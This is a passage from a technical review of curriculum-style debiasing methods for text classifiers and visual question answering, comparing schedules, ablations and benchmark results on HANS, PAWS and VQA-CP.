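Two further experiments replaced parts of the method with more conventional curriculum learning. One divided the data into five buckets by difficulty, so that the mix changed in a few large steps instead of at every epoch. The other kept the initial training set and added difficult examples to it during training, instead of redrawing the set. Lee and colleagues also tried both changes together. All the models in the table are BERT with an adapter.

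| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering | 82.6 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 34.5 |
| Full method | 84.1 | 64.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 | 90.5 | 39.7 |
| Five buckets | 83.4 | 58.0 | 86.7 | 62.4 | 87.9 | 35.6 |
| Accumulation | 82.7 | 50.7 | 84.2 | 59.1 | 89.2 | 30.3 |
| Both changes | 79.8 | 50.1 | 83.2 | 59.8 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

Accumulation also orders examples from biased to unbiased, but it did worse than no ordering on HANS and PAWS. Its score of 30.3% on PAWS is about what a model would get by answering "paraphrase" every time. It improved results only on FEVER-Symmetric, by 2.3 points, and in-distribution accuracy on FEVER fell by the same amount.

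Lee and colleagues attribute this to how often the network repeats the easy examples. The mix of examples at the end of training explains it equally well. A training set that only grows presumably ends up as the whole dataset, with unbiased examples at their natural share. Accumulation would then be nearly the same procedure as sampling with α = 1, and their HANS scores are close, at 50.7% and 51.2%. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to repeat the easy examples just as often but give the unbiased ones extra weight at the end.

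With five buckets, OOD accuracy was lower than with the full method on all three tasks but higher than without ordering. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that frequent changes in the mix help. However, they trained their larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, for only five epochs, so its schedule had just five stages, and the method still raised OOD accuracy. Frequent changes may matter less than the ablation suggests, or a larger model may need fewer of them.

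### A schedule that runs the other way

Five years earlier, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, had used a similar falling exponent for the opposite purpose. They started with debiasing methods that give biased examples little weight, then gradually increased that weight to recover the lost ID accuracy. In their version of reweighting, an example's weight is 1 − *p*. They raised the auxiliary model's probabilities to a power that fell linearly from 1 to a minimum, *a*, and rescaled them to sum to one. As the power falls, the auxiliary model's predictions become less confident and the biased examples regain weight.

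On the invented two-label dataset, the unbiased examples would hold 68% of the total weight at the start. By the end they would hold 54% with *a* = 0.8, 39% with *a* = 0.6 and 10%, their natural share, with *a* = 0. This is a reverse order, shifting emphasis from unbiased to biased examples, but it changes weights instead of sampling.

On MNLI, the change with *a* = 0.8 raised reweighting's score on HANS from 68.6% to 69.7%. On PAWS, however, the F1 score for non-paraphrases (which combines how many the model finds with how often its non-paraphrase predictions are correct) fell from 69.9 to 61.8, compared with 17.6 for BERT without debiasing. When Utama and colleagues lowered *a* step by step on QQP, the PAWS scores also fell, and at *a* = 0 they were back at the level of ordinary training. They concluded that a model can still learn a shortcut from biased examples at the very end of training.

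In the invented dataset, the run with *a* = 0 would still give unbiased examples about a third of the weight at the halfway point. Strongly favouring them in the first half evidently did not protect the model. The runs by Lee and colleagues that probably ended on the natural mix, with α = 1 or with accumulation, also scored close to ordinary training on HANS, although they started by favouring biased examples. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, including the use of full fine-tuning in one and adapters in the other, but both results are easier to explain if the mix late in training matters more than the mix early on.

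### Choosing the settings without OOD data

Users of this method must choose α, β and a learning rate, usually without any data on which the shortcut fails. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they cite their two sweeps to argue that their method is less sensitive to its settings than earlier debiasing methods. However, the sweeps test only their own method, and HANS accuracy in them ranges from 50.1% to 69.4%.

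In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to choosing α. Accuracy on MNLI was 83.8% with both α = 0.3 and α = 0.8, but accuracy on HANS was 67.6% with α = 0.3 and 56.2% with α = 0.8. MNLI accuracy is a poor guide to HANS accuracy in general. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the classification layer and the random order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise without following from it.

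These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone can change the overall score by about 8 points between the best and worst of the 100 runs. Lee and colleagues report the median of three runs for their main results, which reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. The 1.6-point rise in HANS accuracy between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 could easily be chance. The fall from about 62% to 51% is less likely to be, because scores are consistent across several neighbouring settings on each side of it.

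The main adapter result on MNLI corresponds to α = 0.5. Choosing α by ID accuracy would have led to α = 0.7 and a HANS score of 62.3% instead of 64.1%. Choosing it by HANS accuracy would have led to α = 0.1 and a HANS score of 69.4%, but MNLI accuracy would have been about 3 points lower. Lee and colleagues say only that they chose their settings empirically. The choice of α accounts for little of the improvement, since the network with α = 0.7 still beat the plain adapter by 9.8 points.

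They did choose which epoch to report without using HANS, taking the one with the highest ID accuracy from each run. This rule is fair in that anyone could apply it, but it may have put the baseline at a disadvantage. The plain adapter reached its highest ID accuracy at around 100,000 steps, or about 8 of its 20 epochs, and its HANS accuracy kept improving after that, though it fluctuated a lot between checkpoints. With the biased-to-unbiased order, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, so the rule lowered the method's reported OOD accuracy less. Under this rule, the reported network may also come from before the last epoch, in which case it never trained on the final mix.

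Tuning hyperparameters on the test set is often less harmful than textbooks suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares the settings that looked best on validation data with those that looked best on test data, using 36,000 models trained on five image and language datasets. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the two choices gave the same test accuracy in 48% of the runs, almost always because they were the same settings. In most cases, the average advantage from tuning on the test set was smaller than the variation between runs.

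But Fregonara and colleagues drew the validation and test data from the same pool, so a setting that did well on one tended to do well on the other. In the α sweep, the setting chosen on HANS scores 7.1 points higher on HANS than the setting chosen on MNLI. Part of this gap may come from the network with α = 0.1 relying less on word overlap, rather than from overfitting. Still, a method tuned on HANS has a large advantage over one that is not, and reproducing that advantage on a new task would require building a similar test set first.

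The problem is worse on VQA-CP, which has no official validation set. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all methods evaluated on VQA-CP had used the OOD test set to select their models. Research on image classifiers usually relies on group labels, which record both the class and the spurious feature of each validation example. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, selected models by worst-group accuracy for every method it compared, including those designed to work without group labels.

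Even with group labels, a validation set may contain too few unbiased examples to be useful. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small image datasets where the correlation was as strong in the validation data as in the training data. The shortage of minority examples made tuning and model selection unreliable. MNLI would have the same problem. Using their word-overlap rule, Lee and colleagues found 295 unbiased examples among about 393,000 training pairs. At that rate, the 9,815 pairs they used to measure ID accuracy would contain about seven.

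Some of the settings can be removed. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) identifies unbiased examples after training has finished, so there is no early-stopping point to choose. The method applies a fixed perturbation to each input and checks whether the prediction changes, which happens far more often for examples the network has fitted individually than for those it classifies by the shortcut. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. This method would help with the scoring step, but α and β would still need values.

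Utama and colleagues tuned their auxiliary model using only training data. They wanted it to be right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and to give more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. They chose these criteria by adding an artificial shortcut to MNLI, a digit at the start of the hypothesis that usually matched the label, and observing how BERT came to rely on it. An artificial shortcut could also help researchers choose α and β, since it is easy to make test examples on which the shortcut fails. However, a digit is much easier to learn than word overlap, so the best schedule for the digit may not suit word overlap.

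## Dropping biased examples in stages or through the loss

Two methods from 2021 also shift training towards unbiased examples, but both start with the whole dataset in its original proportions instead of holding the unbiased examples back. Lao and colleagues, working on questions about images, remove biased answers from training in stages. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps every example and reduces the influence of the biased ones through the loss.

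### Raising a threshold stage by stage

Stage 1 of Lao's method trains the model on the full dataset for 12 epochs to produce the Visual Sensitive Coefficients. These are high for answers that depend on the image and stay fixed after stage 1.

From stage 2 onwards, an answer contributes to the loss only if its coefficient reaches a threshold. In stage *t* the threshold is

C(t) = d₂ + (t − 2)δ,

so it starts at d₂ and rises by δ at every stage. With a maximum threshold of Cₘₐₓ, the number of stages is

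T = ⌈(Cₘₐₓ − d₂) / δ⌉ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lao multiplies the loss on each answer by 1 if its coefficient is at least C(t), and by 0 if it is lower.

With d₂ = 0, δ = 0.5 and a maximum of 1, the formula gives 1/0.5 + 2 = 4 stages. The table follows four invented photographs, each paired with the question "What colour is the sky?". The clear blue sky and the red sky come from the earlier example. For the grey sky, the image doubles the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.40. The last photograph shows a blue sky at dusk, and the image lowers the probability of "blue" from 0.75 to 0.60.

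| Stage | Threshold | Dusk (−0.22) | Blue (0.06) | Grey (0.69) | Red (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a threshold of 1, the image has to make the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. Many questions have several accepted answers, each with its own coefficient, so a question can lose its most common answer and keep a rarer one.

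Lao got the best results with smaller steps and a slightly higher maximum (δ = 0.25 and Cₘₐₓ = 1.25), which gives seven stages. Each stage after the first lasts two epochs, and the last stage runs for two more at a lower learning rate, for 26 epochs in total.

A network that trains on fewer and fewer answers may forget what it learned from the others. Lao counters this with *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's predictions. At the start of each stage, a frozen copy of the current network becomes the teacher. The network itself, the student, continues training with the loss

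L = L_answers + λ_d · KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student).

The KL divergence grows as the student's predicted probabilities move away from the teacher's. It is zero at the start of every stage because the student begins as an exact copy of the teacher. The best value of λ_d was 0.1.

It is unclear whether a dropped example still affects the student through the teacher. Lao's formula averages the divergence over all the examples in a batch, possibly including those whose answers have a weight of 0, but the pseudocode trains only on the selected examples.

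### Accuracy on a test set with reversed answers

The method raised the accuracy of UpDn, a network that attends to objects detected in the photograph, from 40.75% to 60.74% on VQA-CP v2 and from 38.36% to 61.57% on VQA-CP v1. Two other networks, BAN and MCAN, gained between 19 and 23 points. Even with a fifth of the training data, UpDn reached 52.89% on v2.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* gives a reason to be careful with such numbers. VQA-CP roughly reverses the answer frequencies for each type of question between training and test, so answers that are common in training are rare at test. A method can therefore score well by learning to avoid the common training answers, without getting any better at using the image.

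The paper demonstrates this with a baseline that never uses the image. It identifies the question type from the first few words and guesses at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to each answer's frequency in training. Another baseline runs an ordinary UpDn network and discards its top answer at test time. The table compares both with Lao's results on VQA-CP v2.

| System | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
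|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn (Lao's baseline) | 40.8 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 47.7 |
| UpDn with Lao's method | 60.7 | 88.3 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| Reversed random guesses | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| UpDn with its top answer discarded | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |

Lao's method scores only 5 points higher than the random guesses on yes/no questions, and it scores lower than them on number questions. Judging from the overall scores, about 30% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 55% are "other". With those shares, yes/no and number questions account for almost 19 points of the method's 20-point gain. A system that guessed at random on yes/no and number questions and used ordinary UpDn for the rest would score about 58%. It would be easy to build, because a simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time.

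Lao's threshold also tends to produce this reversal directly. No probability can be greater than 1, so an answer's coefficient cannot exceed −log P(a | Q), where P(a | Q) is the question-only network's probability for answer a. Suppose that network gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 for a question. The coefficient is then at most 0.22 for "yes" and 1.61 for "no". When the threshold reaches 0.25, in stage 3 of the best setting, every example of that question with the answer "yes" is dropped, however clearly the photograph supports it. The network can then reduce its loss on such questions by always answering "no", which is also a good guess on the test set, and only distillation discourages this.

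A reversal like this should reduce ID accuracy. On yes/no questions held out from the training data, the reversed guesses scored 55.4%, while guesses that followed the training frequencies scored 70.1%. Lao reports no ID results, so the size of any reduction from the method is unknown.

Many researchers measure ID accuracy by retraining their method on VQA v2, the dataset VQA-CP v2 was made from. But VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so its answers are more balanced and a method has less bias to reverse. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows the difference with a simple debiasing method that penalises a network for answering correctly when a question is paired with a random image. At the setting with the best overall OOD accuracy, the method lowered ID accuracy by 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP questions but by only 2.7 points after retraining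 on VQA v2.

The paper recommends testing a single trained network on both kinds of data and focusing on "other" questions, where guessing rarely works. By that measure, Lao's method gained 2.4 points with UpDn, 2.9 with BAN and 3.2 with MCAN. These gains are more credible than the 20-point ones because reversing the answers does not easily explain them. But they are small, and Lao does not report how much results varied between runs.

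### What each part of Lao's method adds

Lao tested the value of stage 1 by removing it from the simplified version, which has a single threshold and two stages. In the comparison runs, UpDn trained from scratch on the answers above the threshold.

| Threshold | Overall, with stage 1 | Overall, without | "Other", with stage 1 | "Other", without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 43.2 |
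| 0.75 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 42.8 |
| 1 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 40.7 |
| 1.25 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 49.5 | 39.2 |
| 1.5 | 58.6 | 50.7 | 48.9 | 37.6 |

Stage 1 helps at every threshold, and most clearly on "other" questions. According to Lao, the network first learns which answers are plausible for a question, which narrows the choice when it later has to use the image. A simpler explanation is that the runs without stage 1 left much of the data unused. "Other" questions have many possible answers, so losing examples should hurt most there, and the drop in accuracy does grow as the threshold removes more examples. On yes/no questions, where there is little to learn about the possible answers, skipping stage 1 gave slightly higher accuracy at four of the five thresholds.

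The experiment therefore shows that training on all the data and then on the filtered data is better than training on the filtered data alone. It does not show that the order matters, because Lao did not compare this schedule with runs that used the same data in the opposite order, or mixed together with the same total weight on each answer.

Dividing the filtered phase into more stages added little. The best two-stage run scored 59.0%. The seven-stage schedule scored 1.8 points higher, but Lao credits distillation with 2.5 points, so seven stages without it would score about 58.2%. Without distillation, accuracy hardly improved between epochs 18 and 26, because the network got worse on yes/no and "other" questions.

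Lao also found that small steps worked better than large ones. With a maximum threshold of 1.25, a step of 0.25 gives seven stages and a step of 1 gives four. However, unless Lao capped the threshold at the maximum, the formula for C(t) ends the seven-stage schedule at 1.25 and the four-stage schedule at 2. If there was no cap, the seven-stage schedule may have done better because it ended at a better threshold, since accuracy in the two-stage runs fell from 58.9% at a threshold of 1.25 to 56.8% at 2.

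The threshold mostly affects the questions that are easiest to guess. In the two-stage runs, accuracy on number questions rose from 13.8% at a threshold of 0 to 55.3% at 1.75, while accuracy on "other" questions stayed between 47.3% and 50.2% at every threshold tested. The 60.74% is the highest result from a sweep of thresholds and step sizes scored on VQA-CP itself, so its settings were chosen with knowledge of how far to reverse the answers, which helps the score.

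### Reducing the weight of biased examples gradually

Han and colleagues use a weight that changes smoothly instead of switching from 1 to 0. They train an auxiliary model alongside the main one and give the main model the loss

L = CE(f, y) − λₜ · CE(f, σ̂).

CE is the cross-entropy, *f* is the main model's prediction and *y* is the correct label. σ̂ contains the auxiliary model's probability for the correct label and zeros for all the others. When an example has one correct label, to which the main model gives the probability *p* and the auxiliary model gives *b*, the loss simplifies to

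L = −(1 − λₜb) log p.

This is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by 1 − λₜb. When λₜ is 0, every example has a weight of 1. When λₜ is 1, the weight is 1 − b, the same as in the reweighting method that Utama and colleagues used. Han and colleagues increase it over the run according to

λₜ = sin(πt / 2T),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The schedule of Utama and colleagues ran in the opposite direction.

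The table applies this schedule to the invented dataset from the previous section, which has 9,000 biased examples that score 0.95 and 1,000 unbiased examples that score 0.05. The table keeps the scores fixed, but in practice they change during training because the auxiliary model is still learning.

| Point in training | λₜ | Weight of a biased example | Weight of an unbiased example | Unbiased share of total weight |
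|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| One quarter | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Midpoint | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Three quarters | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 46% |
| End | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 68% |

Han and colleagues introduced the schedule to fix a problem with their earlier method, which kept λ at 1 throughout. With λ fixed at 1, as with other reweighting, examples that the auxiliary model gets right with near certainty contribute almost nothing. If these examples make up a large part of the data, the main model may learn some labels poorly, which Han and colleagues call *bias over-estimation*.

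Over-estimation can also reverse the balance between labels. Suppose 80% of the answers to a type of question are "yes". If the auxiliary model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.20, the two answers have equal total weight, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. But if it is overconfident and gives "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05, then "no" has 83% of the total weight. Han and colleagues found this kind of reversal for VQA-CP questions that begin with "is this". The reversal should help on VQA-CP's test set but do harm almost everywhere else.

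### Accuracy with and without the growing weight

The cleanest comparison uses Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own background colour. Because the colours are spread evenly over the digits, debiasing cannot improve results by reversing the balance of labels. Han and colleagues also tested the same trained networks on both ID and OOD data. In the table, the auxiliary model is a small network that can only use very local patterns such as colour. The OOD test assigns backgrounds at random, and all figures are averages over four runs.

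| Training images with the usual colour | Test | Ordinary training | λ = 1 throughout | Growing λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | ID | 99.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 99% | OOD | 80.1 | 94.2 | 92.3 |
| 99.5% | ID | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| 99.5% | OOD | 58.0 | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| 99.9% | ID | 99.8 | 86.8 | 99.3 |
| 99.9% | OOD | 17.4 | 70.8 | 70.7 |

The growing weight restores nearly all the lost ID accuracy, but it can reduce OOD accuracy, by as much as 6.9 points at 99.5%. An auxiliary model that saw only the background gave similar results, with OOD accuracy lower at 99% and 99.5% and slightly higher at 99.9%. When the auxiliary model was an unrestricted, full-sized network, the growing weight improved both ID and OOD accuracy at all three levels. Such a network can learn the digits as well as the colours, so it gives many labels a high probability by recognising the digit. Keeping λ at 1 then removes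 useful examples from the start.

The gain in ID accuracy might come from weaker debiasing alone, rather than from changing its strength over time. Han and colleagues partly tested this at the 99.9% level by holding λ at 0.95.

| λ | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.9 | 16.2 |
| 0.95 throughout | 100.0 | 63.4 |
| 1 throughout | 91.4 | 71.3 |
| Growing from 0 to 1 | 99.6 | 70.2 |

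Keeping λ constant at 0.95 was enough to restore ID accuracy, so most of the damage came from giving some examples almost no weight. But this scored 6.8 points lower on OOD data than increasing λ during training, even though the increasing λ averaged only about 0.64. This is better evidence for a schedule than anything in Lao's experiments, because the runs differ only in their λ values.

This evidence is still limited. A constant value between 0.95 and 1 might have done well on both tests, and Han and colleagues did not try a weight that falls from 1 to 0. They also report no spread for these runs, and OOD accuracy in their main experiments at this level typically varied by 2 to 4 points. The unbiased examples keep almost their full weight from the first step, so a good result does not support starting with a phase of mostly biased examples.

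On VQA-CP v2, Han and colleagues used auxiliary models for the usual answers to each question type and for the wording of the question. Their in-distribution figures come from retraining on VQA v2, which probably hides some of the drop in in-distribution performance.

| UpDn training | VQA-CP v2 overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.8 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
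| λ = 1 throughout | 57.0 | 87.0 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 59.5 |
| Growing λ | 59.4 | 88.2 | 38.1 | 49.8 | 62.2 |

The growing weight improves OOD accuracy by 2.4 points, and about three-quarters of that comes from number questions. On "other" questions, it adds only 0.4 points, which is no more than the variation between runs, while the debiasing method as a whole gains 4 points over ordinary training.

Han and colleagues also measured how much the network's answers depend on the relevant parts of the image. Reversed guessing would not improve this score, so the score is relevant to the criticism of VQA-CP. It rose from 2.6 with ordinary training to 15.2 with λ at 1 and 13.3 with the growing weight. Debiasing therefore seems to make UpDn use the image more, but the growing weight does not increase this further.

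The schedule made less difference on other datasets. Adversarial SQuAD tests reading comprehension by adding a misleading sentence to each passage. The F1 score was 46.6 with ordinary training, 48.1 with λ at 1 and 48.4 with the growing weight, and all three scored about 88 on ordinary passages. When Han and colleagues added some adversarial passages to the training data, the growing weight had a clearer advantage, scoring 53.9 against 52.4, and it also scored 1.4 points higher on ordinary passages. GQA-OOD, another set of questions about images, has training data that its creators had already balanced. The growing weight improved accuracy on rare answers in only two of six versions of the method. Han and colleagues attribute the small differences to auxiliary models that were rarely confident, which left most weights near 1 whatever the value of λ.

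### Ordering question types instead of examples

*Task Progressive Curriculum Learning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) also orders the training data for VQA-CP, but by difficulty rather than bias. It divides the data into 65 question types, such as "how many", and adds whole types to the training set, hardest first. It measures a type's difficulty by how much the distribution of its losses changes from one pass to the next. Common and rare answers to the same type of question therefore enter training together.

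The method raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer network, from 48.7% to 77.2% on VQA-CP v2 and from 73.1% to 78.0% on VQA v2. Much of the lead over Lao's method comes from the choice of network. In an earlier version of the work (Akl, Cheraghian and colleagues, 2024), UpDn reached 53.6% on VQA-CP v2, about 7 points less than with Lao's method.

The direction of the order seems to matter much less than the rest of the procedure. Akl and colleagues compared hard-to-easy with easy-to-hard training using between 10% and 90% of the training data. Hard-to-easy was ahead by up to 2 points with 30% of the data or more and behind by 2.5 points with 10%. Both directions beat ordinary training by at least 28 points at every size. The reason for this gain is not obvious, since the training set grows until it includes everything, and accumulating data in this way did not help Lee and colleagues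 on HANS or PAWS. VQA-CP's creators also used the same 65 types to separate training answers from test answers, so the method relies on knowing how the test was built, which would not be possible for an unknown shortcut.

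## Results on text classifiers

After a pilot study on BERT, Lee and colleagues designed a schedule for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) that holds back most unbiased examples at first. They tested it on MNLI, FEVER and QQP.

### Shortcut reliance with few trainable parameters

The pilot experiments used adapters and LoRA modules of different sizes on BERT-base, trained on MNLI and FEVER. Each adapter on MNLI was trained for 250,000 steps, or about 20 passes through the data, and HANS accuracy was measured at the checkpoint with the highest MNLI accuracy. As the number of trainable parameters fell, in-distribution accuracy held up fairly well, but out-of-distribution accuracy dropped almost to chance. Most adapter sizes scored close to 50% on HANS.

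To find the cause, Lee and colleagues used hand-written rules to pick out biased and unbiased training examples, then plotted how quickly each network fitted each group. Networks of every size fitted the biased examples quickly, but those with fewer trainable parameters took longer to fit the unbiased ones. Fully fine-tuned BERT fitted the biased examples first and the unbiased ones soon afterwards, and its OOD accuracy improved once it had fitted the biased ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to regularisation, because training only a small set of parameters limits how much the pretrained model can change. That limited change seems to be enough to learn that shared words suggest entailment, but not to learn the exceptions quickly.

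The pilot result may not hold for PEFT in general. On QQP, BERT lost no OOD accuracy with an adapter or LoRA, which scored 34.5% and 34.1% on PAWS, compared with 33.4% for full fine-tuning. Three other PEFT methods scored 3 to 8 points lower than full fine-tuning on PAWS. The number of trainable parameters also cannot fully explain the pilot result. LoRA trained about 580,000 parameters in BERT-base and only about 300,000 in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer one-billion-parameter language model, yet Llama scored higher on HANS (61.3%, compared with 51.0% for BERT).

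Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), however, found in *EDGE* that LoRA performed above chance on HANS after training on SNLI, an older inference dataset. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 64.5%, and GPT-2 scored 58.5%. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, varied LoRA's rank, which sets the size of its correction, from 16, the rank Lee and colleagues used for BERT, to 256. They used CivilComments, where comments that mention certain social groups are more often labelled toxic. At every rank, the gap in accuracy between examples that fit this correlation and examples that break it stayed close to that of full fine-tuning.

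Sun and Troitskii also found that keeping only part of a fine-tuning update can reduce reliance on the shortcut. They fine-tuned all the weights of three language models, then kept only the largest components of the change in each weight matrix. On four datasets, including MNLI, FEVER and QQP, this narrowed the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from returning the model towards its state before fine-tuning. The pilot is therefore good evidence about BERT-base on MNLI and FEVER, but weaker evidence that low-rank training itself increases reliance on shortcuts.

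### Accuracy with and without the order

The main experiments compare ordinary PEFT with PEFT that trains on biased examples first and unbiased examples later. BERT's baselines trained for 20 epochs. The ordered runs trained for 30 or 45 epochs, but each epoch used only part of the data, to keep the number of training steps similar. Llama's baselines trained for five epochs. Each figure in the table is the median of three runs, taken at the epoch with the highest ID accuracy.

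| Model and training | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 62.5 | 85.6 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 33.4 |
| BERT-base, adapter | 82.6 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 34.5 |
| BERT-base, adapter, ordered | 84.1 | 64.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 | 90.5 | 39.7 |
| BERT-base, LoRA | 83.6 | 51.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 | 90.0 | 34.1 |
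| BERT-base, LoRA, ordered | 84.3 | 58.2 | 88.6 | 63.7 | 91.1 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, full fine-tuning | 87.8 | 67.8 | 88.1 | 64.5 | 89.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, adapter | 86.2 | 60.1 | 88.4 | 62.7 | 89.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, adapter, ordered | 86.1 | 64.3 | 89.2 | 66.1 | 89.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA | 86.0 | 61.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 89.1 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA, ordered | 86.3 | 65.1 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 89.5 | 49.9 |

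Training on biased examples first and unbiased examples later raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain was 11.6 points on HANS, for the BERT adapter, whose in-distribution (ID) accuracy on MNLI also rose by 1.5 points. Averaged over the three tasks, the BERT adapter gained about 8 points OOD and 1 point ID. ID accuracy fell in only one of the twelve comparisons, by 0.1 points.

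For BERT, most of the gain from ordering on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric recovers accuracy lost by using PEFT instead of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning without ordering scored 62.5% on HANS and 63.2% on FEVER-Symmetric, and the adapter trained with ordering scored only 1.6 and 0.6 points higher. On PAWS, its lead was larger, at 6.3 points. Lee and colleagues did not report results for ordering with full fine-tuning of BERT-base, so it is unclear whether this would raise OOD accuracy on HANS above 62.5%. Their explanation gives less reason to expect a large gain in that case, because full fine-tuning already learns the unbiased examples fairly quickly.

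The gains were smaller with Llama, averaging 4.3 points for the adapter and 3.7 for LoRA. Llama's plain PEFT models started well above chance on HANS, so ordered training had less room to improve them. Longer training cannot explain the adapter's gains, because the ordered Llama adapter also trained for five epochs and used only part of the data in each. On HANS, Llama with ordered training still scored at least 2.7 points below full fine-tuning.

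Even the ordered networks seem to follow word overlap most of the time. The average on HANS hides this, because a network that relies on overlap gets the entailed half right. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, gives separate figures for a debiased BERT that scored 72.6% overall, with 93.5% on entailed pairs and 51.8% on non-entailed pairs. If the adapters did equally well on entailed pairs, a score of 64.1% would mean about 35% on non-entailed pairs, up from about 12% without ordering. The ordered adapters would still get nearly two-thirds of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

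The PAWS results are harder to interpret. The best of them, 49.9%, is far below the 69% that a network would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", so a network could gain 5 points just by giving that answer more often. Lee and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. But ID accuracy on QQP did not fall, which makes a crude shift towards one answer less likely.

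Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric have about 700 examples each, so a single score has a standard error of nearly 2 points from the choice of examples alone. The 2.1-point gain for Llama with LoRA on FEVER-Symmetric is about 15 examples. HANS is large, but accuracy on it varies a lot between runs. In the 100 BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. The results point in a consistent direction across models and tasks, which is more convincing than the exact size of any gain.

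A test with BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, compared the order with random sampling instead of ordinary training.

| BERT-large | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 86.2 | 63.5 | 87.5 | 63.8 |
| Biased-to-unbiased order | 87.1 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 66.5 |

Random sampling presumably draws a new subset at every epoch without using the bias scores. If so, the 5.7-point gain on HANS does not come only from training on changing subsets. Lee and colleagues do not say how large the random subsets were or which fine-tuning method they used, so the amount of training may also have differed.

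The order also helped with *prompt-tuning*, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short sequence of vectors added to its input. With Llama, HANS accuracy rose from 52.3% to 58.6% and FEVER-Symmetric accuracy from 53.9% to 57.0%. BERT did not improve significantly. Lee and colleagues suspect that smaller models need a more flexible method, such as an adapter, to learn from unbiased examples. On seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, the ordered BERT adapter beat the plain one by 0.1 to 1.6 points. GLUE measures accuracy on typical data, so these results suggest that the order does no harm there, but they do not test whether the model relies on shortcuts.

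### How quickly the networks fit unbiased examples

Lee and colleagues report that training on biased examples first roughly doubles the speed at which PEFT networks fit unbiased examples. They measured this on MNLI with the same rule-based groups of training examples as in the pilot. The improvement was greatest for LoRA, which had been the slowest. The schedule withholds unbiased examples at first but makes up for the delay by drawing them more often later.

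The faster fitting comes partly from that extra practice. The 295 unbiased examples belong to the training set, so a network can fit them by memorising them instead of learning to read the sentences properly. The curves still indirectly support the bias scores, because a schedule built on the auxiliary model's scores sped up learning on the examples that count as unbiased under the hand-written rule, even though the auxiliary model never used that rule.

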